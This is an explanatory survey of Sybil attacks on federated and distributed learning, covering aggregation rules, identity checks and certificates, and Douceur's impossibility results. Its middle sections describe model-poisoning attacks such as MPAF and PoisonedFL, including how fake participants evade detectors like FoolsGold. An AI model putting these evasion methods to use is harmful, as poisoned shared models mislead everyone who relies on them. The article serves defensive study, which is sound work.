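# Registration and Identity Checks Against Sybil Attacks in Federated and Distributed Learning

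## Federated learning, Byzantine participants and Sybil attacks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. Phones or hospitals each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to a central server that combines them. Distributed training more broadly pools hardware in much the same way, often on public data, where computing power is the scarce resource.

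In federated and distributed learning, the model takes in contributions from parties whom nobody directly supervises. Most defences against bad contributions only work if the good ones outnumber them. This is hard to guarantee because one party can join under many names to gain influence, which is called a Sybil attack. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* that a group of hospitals that receives ten updates cannot tell whether they came from ten hospitals or from one adversary with ten accounts. Registration under checked identities is an attempt to ensure that each participant is counted only once.

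### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with mobile phones in mind. Photos and typed messages make good training data, but they are private, so the method leaves them on the phone. Each device, person or organisation that trains and sends updates is called a participant, and the server that combines the updates is called the aggregator.

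A round starts when the aggregator picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current model. Every chosen participant splits its own data into small batches and, batch by batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. It may go through its data several times. Then it sends the new parameters back, and the aggregator takes a weighted mean:

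$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1},\qquad n=\sum_k n_k$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ denotes the parameters that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total across all participants in the round. In this procedure, called federated averaging, the result becomes the shared model for the next round.

The weights make sense if everyone is honest, since a phone with a thousand examples provides more information for training than a phone with ten. But the aggregator never sees the data, so it has to trust the declared $n_k$. Suppose ten hospitals hold 1,000 records each. An eleventh participant that declares 10,000 records gets half of the total weight. It gets the same share by joining ten times and declaring 1,000 records each time. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, note that an attacker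 can easily inflate the declared number by generating more data or copying what it has. A cap on declared sizes would stop the inflated declaration but would not stop a participant from joining ten times.

McMahan and colleagues put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They also saw a privacy advantage in averaging, because it doesn't require knowing who sent each update, so participants could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. Requiring participants to register reduces that anonymity.

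### Training without a central server

When volunteers pool their computers over the internet, a single server becomes a bottleneck because everyone's full update has to pass through it. Peer-to-peer training spreads the averaging over the participants. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) builds on a scheme called butterfly all-reduce, in which each peer cuts its gradient (the vector of proposed parameter changes) into as many slices as there are peers. Each peer collects everyone's version of one slice, combines them and sends the result back. For a vector of $d$ numbers, each peer carries traffic on the order of $d$, while a central server with $n$ participants would carry on the order of $dn$.

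Every participant therefore also aggregates one slice of the gradients, so a malicious one can return a false result for that slice as well as send a false gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the training data are public, so any peer can recompute another's gradient and catch a false one, but nobody outside a hospital can do this with the hospital's records.

In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) tested peer-to-peer training with 40 volunteers, who trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, on 91 devices in eight days. The peers found one another through a distributed hash table, a lookup table stored across the peers themselves.

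Later runs are far bigger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant contributed at least eight data-centre GPUs and uploaded compressed updates to cloud storage. A validator, a node that scores the uploads, selected at most 20 of them per round. Every participant then downloaded the selected uploads and averaged them with equal weight, regardless of declared sample sizes, so a participant's share of the average depended on how many of those uploads were its own.

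Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a 40-day run in which 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Each machine held only one section of the model and averaged its parameters with those of the other machines holding the same section.

### Byzantine participants, Sybils and impersonators

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything. The causes can include malice, crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable connections. The definition is deliberately pessimistic. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) allows that Byzantine machines may collude and may know the whole system, including the learning algorithm.

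An entity is a real party, such as a person or a hospital, and an identity is a name or key that an entity uses to take part. An entity may have several identities, and they are Sybil identities if it runs them to gain more influence than one participant should have. John Douceur, who first described the attack in peer-to-peer systems, traced it to the lack of an authority that vouches for identities.

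A participant can run several machines without mounting a Sybil attack. The sahajBERT volunteers averaged more than two devices each, and the organisers allowed this because every extra device did extra work. They did ask people not to run two GPU sessions at once on the same free cloud service. An extra identity is a Sybil when it gives its owner more influence than one participant should have, so whoever runs a system first has to decide how much influence that is.

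In an impersonation attack, the attacker sends messages in the name of an existing participant. Unlike a Sybil attack, this adds no new names to the list of participants, and the blame falls on the victim.

An attacker can also take over real participants, and Fung and colleagues allow their attacker both to open new accounts and to compromise honest ones. In a federation of ten honest hospitals, an attacker who breaks into four controls four of the ten updates, and must break into another hospital to control a fifth. An attacker who instead invents ten hospitals controls ten of twenty updates, and in an open system may need only ten more keys to add another ten. Identity checks work against invented hospitals, but not against a registered hospital that has been hacked or decides to cheat. Tertulino and colleagues leave such credentialed insiders to other defences.

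### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

A weighted mean cannot withstand even one Byzantine participant. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in one line. Say the aggregator computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not zero. An attacker who holds the last place and wants the outcome to be some vector $U$ sends

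$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$. The attacker has to know the other updates to hit $U$ exactly, but a very large vector does damage without any such knowledge.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits what a minority of participants can do. Yin and colleagues analyse two such rules, which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median keeps the middle value of those the participants sent for a parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the rest.

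Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, picks one whole update. The obvious way to do this would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluders can defeat that. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends a vector at the new centre and wins. Krum therefore ignores distant updates. With $n$ participants, at most $f$ of them Byzantine, it gives each update the score

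$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$, and it selects the update with the lowest score.

The guarantee requires $n>2f+2$, which ensures that at least one of the $n-f-2$ neighbours is honest. At most $f$ of them can be Byzantine, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest. With ten participants, the guarantee therefore allows at most three Byzantine ones. The proof also requires the honest updates to be reasonably close together.

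For example, if five participants send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50 for a single parameter, the mean is 10.82. The median is 1.1, the trimmed mean with $\beta=0.2$ is about 1.13, and Krum with $f=1$ selects 1.1.

The three rules count updates, so $f$ is a number of identities, which the proofs treat as fixed in advance. Yin and colleagues show that even for strongly convex problems, a well-behaved class, no algorithm can remove an error term proportional to the Byzantine fraction. An attacker who can register identities at will can raise that fraction, and none of the three rules guarantees anything once Sybils make up half of the participants.

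### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. The public key, or an address computed from it, can serve as a name. A computer can make a new pair in a moment at practically no cost, so a key alone shows only that someone made it, and Tertulino and colleagues assume that their attacker has as many pairs as it likes.

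A digital signature is a short value that the owner of a private key computes from that key and a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. To prevent impersonation, Gorbunov and colleagues require all peers to declare a public key and sign every message they broadcast. Signing also makes lying riskier, because two contradictory messages signed by the same peer are evidence against it, and the other peers ban it.

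A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody can feasibly find a second input that matches it. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is a sentence or a model. Tertulino and colleagues have hospitals record only the digest of each update on a shared ledger, so the size of each entry doesn't depend on the size of the model. Digests also let others detect whether a participant has changed an update after committing to it. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, peers broadcast the hashes of their gradients before the averaging starts. If someone later accuses a peer of cheating, all the others recompute its gradient and check it against the hash.

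A certificate, or credential, is a signed statement in which an authority, the issuer, ties a public key to an identity it has checked. In the Agora run, the issuer was a service named the Authorizer. Its credentials contained the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry time. When two machines connected, each checked the other's credential without contacting the Authorizer. Each verified the Authorizer's signature, then had the other sign the opening messages of the connection to prove that it held the matching private key. A copied credential is therefore useless without that key. How useful a certificate is depends on what the issuer checked before signing it. For sahajBERT, Diskin and colleagues checked that a volunteer could log in to an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and that the username was on the organisers' list.

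### Three questions for an identity check

Someone who receives an update and wants to check its origin can ask three questions:

1. Did this key send this message?
2. Is the key on the list of admitted participants, the registry?
3. Does each entity have only one entry on that list?

A valid signature shows that a message was signed with a particular key, and a registry entry or valid certificate shows that someone admitted that key. Neither shows whether two registry entries belong to the same entity. To determine that, whoever fills the registry needs evidence from outside the system, such as a hospital's licence.

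Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the Covenant-72B run, passes the first two tests and fails the last. Participants register a hotkey, a key for everyday use, and pay a fee in the network's own currency. According to Bittensor's documentation, the hotkey then holds one of at most 256 numbered slots in a typical subnet, the part of the network devoted to one task. The hotkey signs its owner's transactions, and anyone can look up whether it holds a slot. Each slot needs its own hotkey, but Bittensor's *working with keys* explains that one owner can create many hotkeys under a single master key, so an owner who wants five slots makes five hotkeys and pays five times. The fee rises with each registration and falls again over time, which makes extra identities more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

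Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 unique peers in their run. They call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because slots can pass from one participant to another. The bound holds only if nobody had more than one slot. Their validator marks down peers that seem to copy others, so an owner gains little from idle duplicates. But an owner with five slots that each do plausible work could still get five shares of the average.

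Signed certificates alone do not stop one person from holding several accounts. The Authorizer in the Agora run tested each machine's hardware and connection, verified that its software was unmodified, and made it authenticate, so that the operators could bar a single machine or a whole identity. None of these checks establishes that a person has only one account. Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor machines and 208 internet addresses that were admitted at least once. Neither figure is the number of people who took part, since a whole office can share one address and one person can rent machines at ten different addresses.

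## What extra identities do to the combined model

Suppose ten honest participants hold equal amounts of data, and an attacker registers $S$ Sybil identities that each declare the same amount. If the aggregator takes a plain average, the attacker's share of the weight is

$$\frac{S}{10+S}$$

One Sybil gets 9%, five get a third, ten get half and forty get 80%.

An attacker often needs much less than half of the weight. Fung and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ten honest participants who each held images of a single digit. The attacker's Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one Sybil, the trained model classified 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and with two it classified 96.2% of them as 7s. Two Sybils among twelve participants have only a sixth of the weight, but they outnumbered the one honest participant who had images of 1s. Accuracy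 on the other nine digits barely changed, from 90.2% to 88.8%.

The median is harder to manipulate. If there are ten honest participants and nine Sybils, and all the Sybils send the same very high value for some parameter, the middle of the nineteen values is the highest one sent by an honest participant. Nine Sybils can therefore push the median to the edge of the honest range, but no further. With ten Sybils, the usual convention is to average the two middle values, one honest and one from a Sybil, so the attacker can move the result as far as it likes. With eleven, the middle value itself comes from a Sybil, and the attacker can set it to anything.

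Krum loses its guarantee sooner. The guarantee requires $n>2f+2$. Here $n=10+S$, and $f=S$ if the aggregator somehow knows the number of Sybils. The condition becomes $10+S>2S+2$, or $S<8$, so the guarantee fails at eight Sybils. Krum may still pick an honest update then, but if nine Sybils submit identical updates, it picks one of theirs. It scores each update by its distance to the nearest $n-f-2=8$ others and selects the lowest score. Each of the nine updates has eight exact copies, so its score is zero.

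Limiting everyone to one identity doesn't prevent inflated sample sizes. One registered attacker who declares ten times the normal size has as much weight as ten Sybils. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and also describes a version in which attackers with very little data declare a normal amount. A limit on identities therefore also needs a cap on declared sizes or equal weights for everyone. Even with truthful sizes, the two largest registered participants in the hospital experiments of Tertulino and colleagues could ruin the model without any Sybils.

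### The luck of the draw

Since the aggregator picks participants at random for each round, the draw sometimes favours the attacker. Suppose 1,000 honest participants and 250 Sybils have registered, and the aggregator draws 20 of them per round. A fifth of the registrants are Sybils, so an average round contains four. The chance that Sybils fill at least half of a round is approximately

$$P(X\ge 10)=\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{20-k}\approx 0.0026$$

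or 0.26%. That looks safe for a single round, but training takes many rounds. The chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is $1-(1-0.0026)^{1000}$, about 92.6%. (The formula treats the 20 draws as independent. The aggregator actually draws without replacement, which lowers the two figures slightly, to 0.24% and 91%.) A strict majority of eleven or more Sybils is rarer, but over 1,000 rounds it still has a 43% chance of occurring.

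Robust rules have to allow for this variation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) studies federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the mean. Its algorithm takes the number of Byzantine participants to tolerate per round as an input, and its analysis assumes that no round exceeds this number. An operator who knew that a fifth of the registrants were Sybils might set it to four, a fifth of the 20 participants in a round, but 37% of rounds would contain five or more Sybils. Krum can tolerate at most eight among 20, and about one round in a hundred would contain more.

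Larger groups make rounds with an unusually high share of Sybils much less likely. With 100 participants per round, the chance that half are Sybils falls below one in a billion. But the average share stays at 20%, and some attacks don't depend on rounds with a higher share.

### Attacks with invented participants

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, classified the aims and strategies of Sybil attackers. One aim is poisoning, or steering the model towards wrong answers. They also described a denial-of-service attack called training inflation, which targets the training process rather than any particular answer.

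Most earlier poisoning attacks assumed that the attacker had taken over real participants and could use their data. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, gave the attacker only invented participants with no data. These receive the current model $w^t$ whenever the aggregator selects them, like everyone else, and that is all the attacker knows. The attacker picks a bad model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every Sybil sends

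$$g^t=\lambda\,(w'-w^t)$$

This update points from the current model to the bad one. The factor $\lambda$, which Cao and Gong set to a million by default, makes the update large.

Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine participants. Under plain averaging, ten Sybils were enough to reduce the model to random guessing on all three datasets. The trimmed mean did better, but on Purchase, a dataset for predicting customers' shopping styles, 100 Sybils still lowered the model's accuracy by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. They had even configured the trimmed mean with the number of Sybils to expect. Drawing only 1% of participants per round made little difference.

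The trimmed mean can fail even when it discards every value the Sybils send. Suppose 100 Sybils send enormous positive values for some parameter. The rule removes the 100 largest values, which are theirs, and also the 100 smallest, which are honest. The average of the remaining values is slightly too high. Since the Sybils aim at the same bad model in every round, these small errors can add up.

Cao and Gong also tried norm clipping, which shrinks every update that exceeds a length limit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the best setting gave an accuracy of 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 for the unattacked model. Tighter limits weakened the attack further but also shrank honest updates.

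Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF's updates partly cancel out across rounds. In the later part of a run, more than 35% of its pushes on individual parameters reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by choosing at random, at the start, whether to push each parameter up or down. All the Sybils keep to those choices for the whole run.

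The attacker does vary the size of the Sybils' updates. It estimates the genuine updates from the shared model's last change and copies their relative sizes to make the Sybils less conspicuous. It also counts how many parameters have moved in the intended direction over the last 50 rounds. If a defence had filtered out the Sybils, only about half would have done so, by chance. When the count isn't clearly above half, the Sybils reduce the scale of their updates by 30%, down to a set minimum.

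Xie and colleagues ran this with 1,200 genuine participants and 240 Sybils, and the aggregator drew a tenth of them per round. These are the error rates on MNIST, where random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time:

| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

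Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that averages several selected updates. FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes itself.

The attack's success varied with the dataset and the defence. On Purchase, the FLAME defence kept the error to 28%, up from 12% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood an attack with only 60 Sybils, while the other defences failed.

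Xie and colleagues then built a detector for participants whose updates keep pushing in the same directions. It easily caught the Sybils until the attacker made them reverse a random 8% or so of the directions in each round. After that, it found none of them, and the attack still worked.

### Judging updates by their content

A defence that ignores identities has to rely on some assumption about how honest and dishonest updates differ, commonly that honest updates resemble each other. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that compare each update with a reference and treat large deviations as suspicious. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by direction and treats the dominant, dense cluster as benign. However, an attacker with enough Sybils can supply the dominant cluster.

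Fung and colleagues tested Multi-Krum against Sybils. The honest participants had different data, so their updates were widely scattered, while the Sybils' updates lay close together. As a result, Multi-Krum removed the honest updates.

FoolsGold, their own defence, makes the opposite assumption. Honest participants have different data and should differ, while Sybils share a goal and should look suspiciously alike. In each round, the aggregator takes these steps:

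1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far. Single updates are noisy because they come from small random batches of data, but a shared goal shows up in the totals.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals of every two participants. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Parameters with more influence on the model's output can count for more.
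3. It finds $v_i$, participant $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else.
4. If $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest participant who happens to resemble a Sybil.
5. It gives each participant the score $\alpha_i=1-\max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all the scores by the largest, so that at least one participant has a score of 1.
6. It replaces each score by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and uses the result as that participant's weight.

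For example, suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.2 to an honest participant. Pardoning reduces the honest participant's similarity to about 0.04, so its score is 0.96, while each Sybil's score is 0.02. After the division, the scores are 1 and about 0.02. With $\kappa=1$, the last step turns any score below about 0.38 into 0 and any score above about 0.62 into 1, so the honest participant gets full weight and the Sybils get none.

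Without the last step of FoolsGold, the attacker could make up for low scores by adding more Sybils. If 990 Sybils each kept a weight of 0.02, their combined weight would be about 20, while ten honest participants could have at most 10. Fung and colleagues tested an attack with 990 Sybils and ten honest participants. FoolsGold stopped it, but the attack succeeded when they removed the last step.

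FoolsGold does not stop a lone attacker, because no accomplice is sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest running Multi-Krum alongside it for that case. In one experiment with a single attacker, FoolsGold also wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker. The aggregator has to see every individual update, so FoolsGold cannot work with secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

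Sybils can also disguise their similarity. If one adds a random vector $\zeta$ to its update and another subtracts the same vector, the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged. This noise defeated FoolsGold when it compared all parameters, but not when it compared only the most important tenth or fewer, because the noise was in parameters that hardly affected the result. An attacker can also compute how similar its Sybils look and send poison only when the similarity is low enough. At a very cautious threshold, this took at least ten Sybils for each honest participant with opposing data, which is little obstacle if identities are easy to obtain. In the hospital experiments of Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold withstood identical Sybils but failed against noisy ones.

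Peer-to-peer training makes the comparison harder because each participant receives updates only from its neighbours. An attacker can spread its Sybils so thinly that no honest participant has two of them as neighbours. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to this setting in a system called SybilWall, where participants pass on signed running totals of other participants' models. Each participant can then compare a neighbour's total with those of participants further away, and the signatures stop participants who relay the totals from altering them.

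Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants, each with at most eight neighbours. The attack became less successful as the number of connections from Sybils to honest participants rose, so extra Sybils were a disadvantage to the attacker. A single attacker could still poison the model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, and they name click farms, which have plenty, as a case where this assumption would fail.

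FLTrust doesn't compare participants with each other at all. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small, clean dataset and compute its own update $g_0$ from it. Each participant's update $g_i$ gets a trust score, which is its cosine similarity to $g_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

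$$g=\frac{\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad T_i=\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big)$$

With FLTrust, sybils can't corrupt the combined model just by being in the majority. When the server held fewer than 100 examples and 60% of participants were malicious, the error on MNIST was 4%, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. This held even for an attack designed specifically against FLTrust.

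FLTrust needs the server's data to be clean and to roughly match what the participants hold, which is hard to meet if federated learning was chosen because the server has no such data. As the table shows, PoisonedFL later raised FLTrust's error on the same digits to 89%, with Sybils making up only a sixth of the participants. The attack worked much better against FLTrust when it copied the relative sizes of genuine updates.

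### How many Sybils are realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious participants. The attacks it reviews assumed up to 25%, and the defences up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has around a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones.

For systems with many phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% compromised phones realistic if the attacker can only tamper with training data, and 0.01% if the attacker controls the updates the phones send. Phones cost about $25 each, and the attacker would have to break their security, avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app, and a team that could do this might prefer bank fraud or ransomware.

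With shares this small, they found that even plain averaging kept working, though not always well. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants tampered with their data, and to 73.4% when only 0.01% manipulated their model updates directly. Robust aggregation rules usually lost less than one percentage point, even with 1% malicious participants. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was also very effective against tampered data.

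These shares apply to phones that an attacker has to buy or break into. For Sybils, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems, which serve real users, already have adequate protection. They write that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation, the checks that a device is genuine, instead of deploying federated learning. So their conclusion that production systems are robust depends on working identity checks.

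Cao and Gong reject that assumption. An ordinary computer can run many free Android emulators at once, and the attacker fully controls them and has no malware scanner to evade. Cao and Gong also dispute the argument that later rounds repair the harm done by rare attackers. If the aggregator selects a malicious participant near the end of training, few rounds are left to repair the damage.

But their experiments begin with the Sybils already admitted, so they measure the damage emulated phones could do without testing whether those phones would pass the checks of a system like Gboard. The low shares of attacker-controlled clients in Shejwalkar and colleagues' work are plausible where such checks work, while the higher shares in the fake-client papers are plausible where anyone can join.

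Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compare the cost of creating fake participants with the cost of compromising real ones. They accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep out large numbers of fakes, but think applications built on third-party code may not. In their example, it costs $1 to control a hijacked device, and one device in a hundred runs the target application and has real data. Compromising a hundred real participants would then cost $10,000, compared with $100 for a hundred fakes.

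They also tested a mixture, in which the attacker takes over a few real participants and uses their images to train a generator that makes data for the fakes. With malicious participants making up 20% of the total, and the median as the defence, they got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Attacker | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fakes | $251 | 32.8% |
| 3 real participants and 247 fakes | $300 | 11.7% |
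| 200 real participants | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Using data from three real devices, the fake participants did almost as much damage as 200 hijacked ones. An identity check that kept out all the fakes would leave this attacker with three participants out of about a thousand.

More recent work also treats verification as a serious obstacle. *XFED* (2026) says that a successful attack typically needs to compromise roughly 20% of participants, which it calls impractical. It argues that fake participants take little effort to create but that client verification makes them easier to detect, so it studies malicious participants that don't coordinate. Xie and colleagues concede that their attack is harder to carry out against a small group of verified banks or hospitals.

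*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists two barriers to mass registration: identity management on a blockchain and a limit on how many new participants can join per round. On its own, such a limit mostly delays an attacker. If five newcomers can join each round, an attacker can bring in 250 Sybils in 50 rounds, and honest newcomers must compete with them for places.

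## Telling strangers apart without an authority

If no central authority vouches for newcomers, the participants in a training run have to judge for themselves whether two names belong to two different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved four lemmas about how well participants can do this. He concluded that without a central authority, an attacker can always appear under several names, except under conditions that no large system can meet. The paper covers peer-to-peer systems in general, but its lemmas also apply to the work tests, trial periods and vouching that open training runs might use.

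### Entities and identities on a shared network

Douceur's model contains correct entities, which follow the protocol, and faulty ones, which may do anything their resources allow. They all connect to one shared network that delivers every message to everyone. Entities observe each other only through these messages, which they sort by identity. An identity is a label that persists from one message to the next, and a hash of a public key is enough.

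Each correct entity presents one identity, while a faulty entity may present one legitimate identity and any number of counterfeits. Ideally, the system would accept all legitimate identities and no counterfeits.

Douceur's model makes assumptions that help the defenders. The network delivers every message within a bounded time, nobody can block it by flooding it with traffic, and nobody can break public-key cryptography. These assumptions strengthen the negative results, since a defence that fails under them is unlikely to work on the real internet. The model does rule out direct cables between entities, because a cable shows that a separate party is at the other end, and whoever laid it has in effect acted as an authority.

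An entity can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other entities that it doesn't fully trust. Douceur assumes there is no trusted agency and examines the other two sources.

### Testing a stranger's resources

Without outside help, two entities can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. The tester therefore requires every identity to prove it has a certain amount of resources, which can't be more than the weakest honest entity has.

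Lemma 1 follows from this. Let $r_M$ be the resources of the weakest entity that the system wants to admit, and suppose that an attacker has $\rho$ times as much. Then the attacker can present

$$g=\lfloor\rho\rfloor$$

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof is that $g$ separate minimal entities could pass with total resources of $g\,r_M$. The attacker has at least that much, so it can do whatever they would have done. If the weakest participant has one graphics card and the attacker has ten, the attacker gets ten identities.

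A well-designed test can at least hold the attacker to that number. Douceur describes three:

- For bandwidth, the tester broadcasts a request and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time.
- For storage, it sends each identity a large amount of unique data that can't be compressed, and later asks for random excerpts.
- For computation, it sends each identity a random number $y$ and asks for values $x$ and $z$ such that the hash of $x$, $y$ and $z$ strung together ends in $n$ zero bits. The only way to find them is trial and error. With $n=20$ it takes about a million attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one.

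Lemma 2 shows that the tester must examine all identities at the same time. Otherwise a single attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass under another, as many times as it likes. If the system tested one newcomer per day, an attacker with one graphics card could collect a hundred identities in a hundred days.

Testing storage partly avoids this problem, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data. An attacker that deletes one identity's data to make room for another's will eventually be unable to produce an excerpt. But the test only works if it fills most of an entity's disk, which leaves honest entities little room for useful work. Douceur suggests making the test data useful, for example by having entities store encrypted files.

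### Letting participants vouch for each other

Testing every identity directly is a lot of work in a large system, so an entity might accept a stranger once $q$ identities it already trusts vouch for the stranger. By Lemma 3, a group $F$ of faulty entities can then introduce an unlimited number of counterfeit identities if it has at least $q$ members, or if its total resources at least equal those of $q+|F|$ minimally capable entities.

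With $q$ members the proof is immediate, since they simply vouch for whomever they like. A smaller group first has to obtain $q$ identities by passing resource tests. Member $k$, with resources $r_k$, can get $\lfloor r_k/r_M\rfloor$ of them. Rounding down costs each member less than one identity, so

$$\sum_{k\in F}\left\lfloor\frac{r_k}{r_M}\right\rfloor\;\ge\;\frac{r_F}{r_M}-|F|\;\ge\;q$$

where $r_F$ is the group's total. Say three vouchers are required, and two attackers each have 2.5 times the minimum. They can pass the tests under two names each. Three of those four names can then vouch for a fifth, a sixth and a thousandth, none of which takes any resources at all.

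By Lemma 4, if the correct entities don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can present $\lfloor |C|/q\rfloor$ identities, where $|C|$ is the number of correct entities and $q$ is the number of vouchers an identity needs. With 100 correct entities and a requirement of 20 vouchers, the attacker can divide the entities into five groups of 20 and pass each group's tests in turn under a different name. Each of the five names then has 20 honest vouchers, so every correct entity accepts all five.

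To prevent this, everyone has to test at the same time, so an honest newcomer faces many tests at once. For computational tests, Douceur's solution is for the newcomer to string all the puzzles together and search for one ending that gives the required zeros. Each tester finds its own number in the string and treats the rest as $x$ and $z$. An attacker might try to combine the puzzles that one tester sent to several of the attacker's identities, but the tester would notice that they all returned the same string.

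Later work tried to base vouching on existing friendships. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) reviews defences that treat participants as points in a social network. An attacker can create any number of links among fake identities, but each link to an honest participant requires a real person's trust. If there are few such links, the fake identities form a cluster that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network.

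These defences assume that the attacker has befriended few honest people and that honest people are well connected to each other. A random walk from friend to friend must reach a nearly random point in their network within 10 to 15 steps, even among a million people. Volunteers who answer a public call for graphics cards usually have no links to each other, so there is no network to analyse. Hospitals in one region may well know each other, but if the existing members decide who is a real hospital, they are acting as the authority that Douceur's model leaves out.

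### One third becomes one thirtieth

Douceur combined the lemmas into a simple formula. If a system tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of false identities, and each attacker can present $g$ of them, the system tolerates only a fraction

$$\frac{\varphi}{g}$$

of false entities. A system that withstands one third of its identities being false withstands only one thirtieth of its entities being false when $g=10$.

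The formula is slightly too strict, because false identities also increase the total. With 29 honest entities and one attacker with ten identities, 10 of 39 identities are false, or 26%. The share reaches one third when there are 20 honest entities, so the exact limit is one attacker in 21 entities. Even so, a rule that could tolerate seven attackers among 21 entities if each had one identity can tolerate only one attacker with ten.

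### Hidden authorities

Some systems that seem to manage without an authority rely on one indirectly, which Douceur calls implicit certification. His examples include CFS, a shared storage system that named each computer partly by a hash of its internet address, and EMBASSY, a platform that relied on cryptographic keys built into hardware. Both made extra identities harder to get. CFS could rely on addresses being scarce because an organisation, ICANN, oversees how they are handed out. EMBASSY's keys were trustworthy only if the manufacturer, Wave Systems, had put them in the hardware properly.

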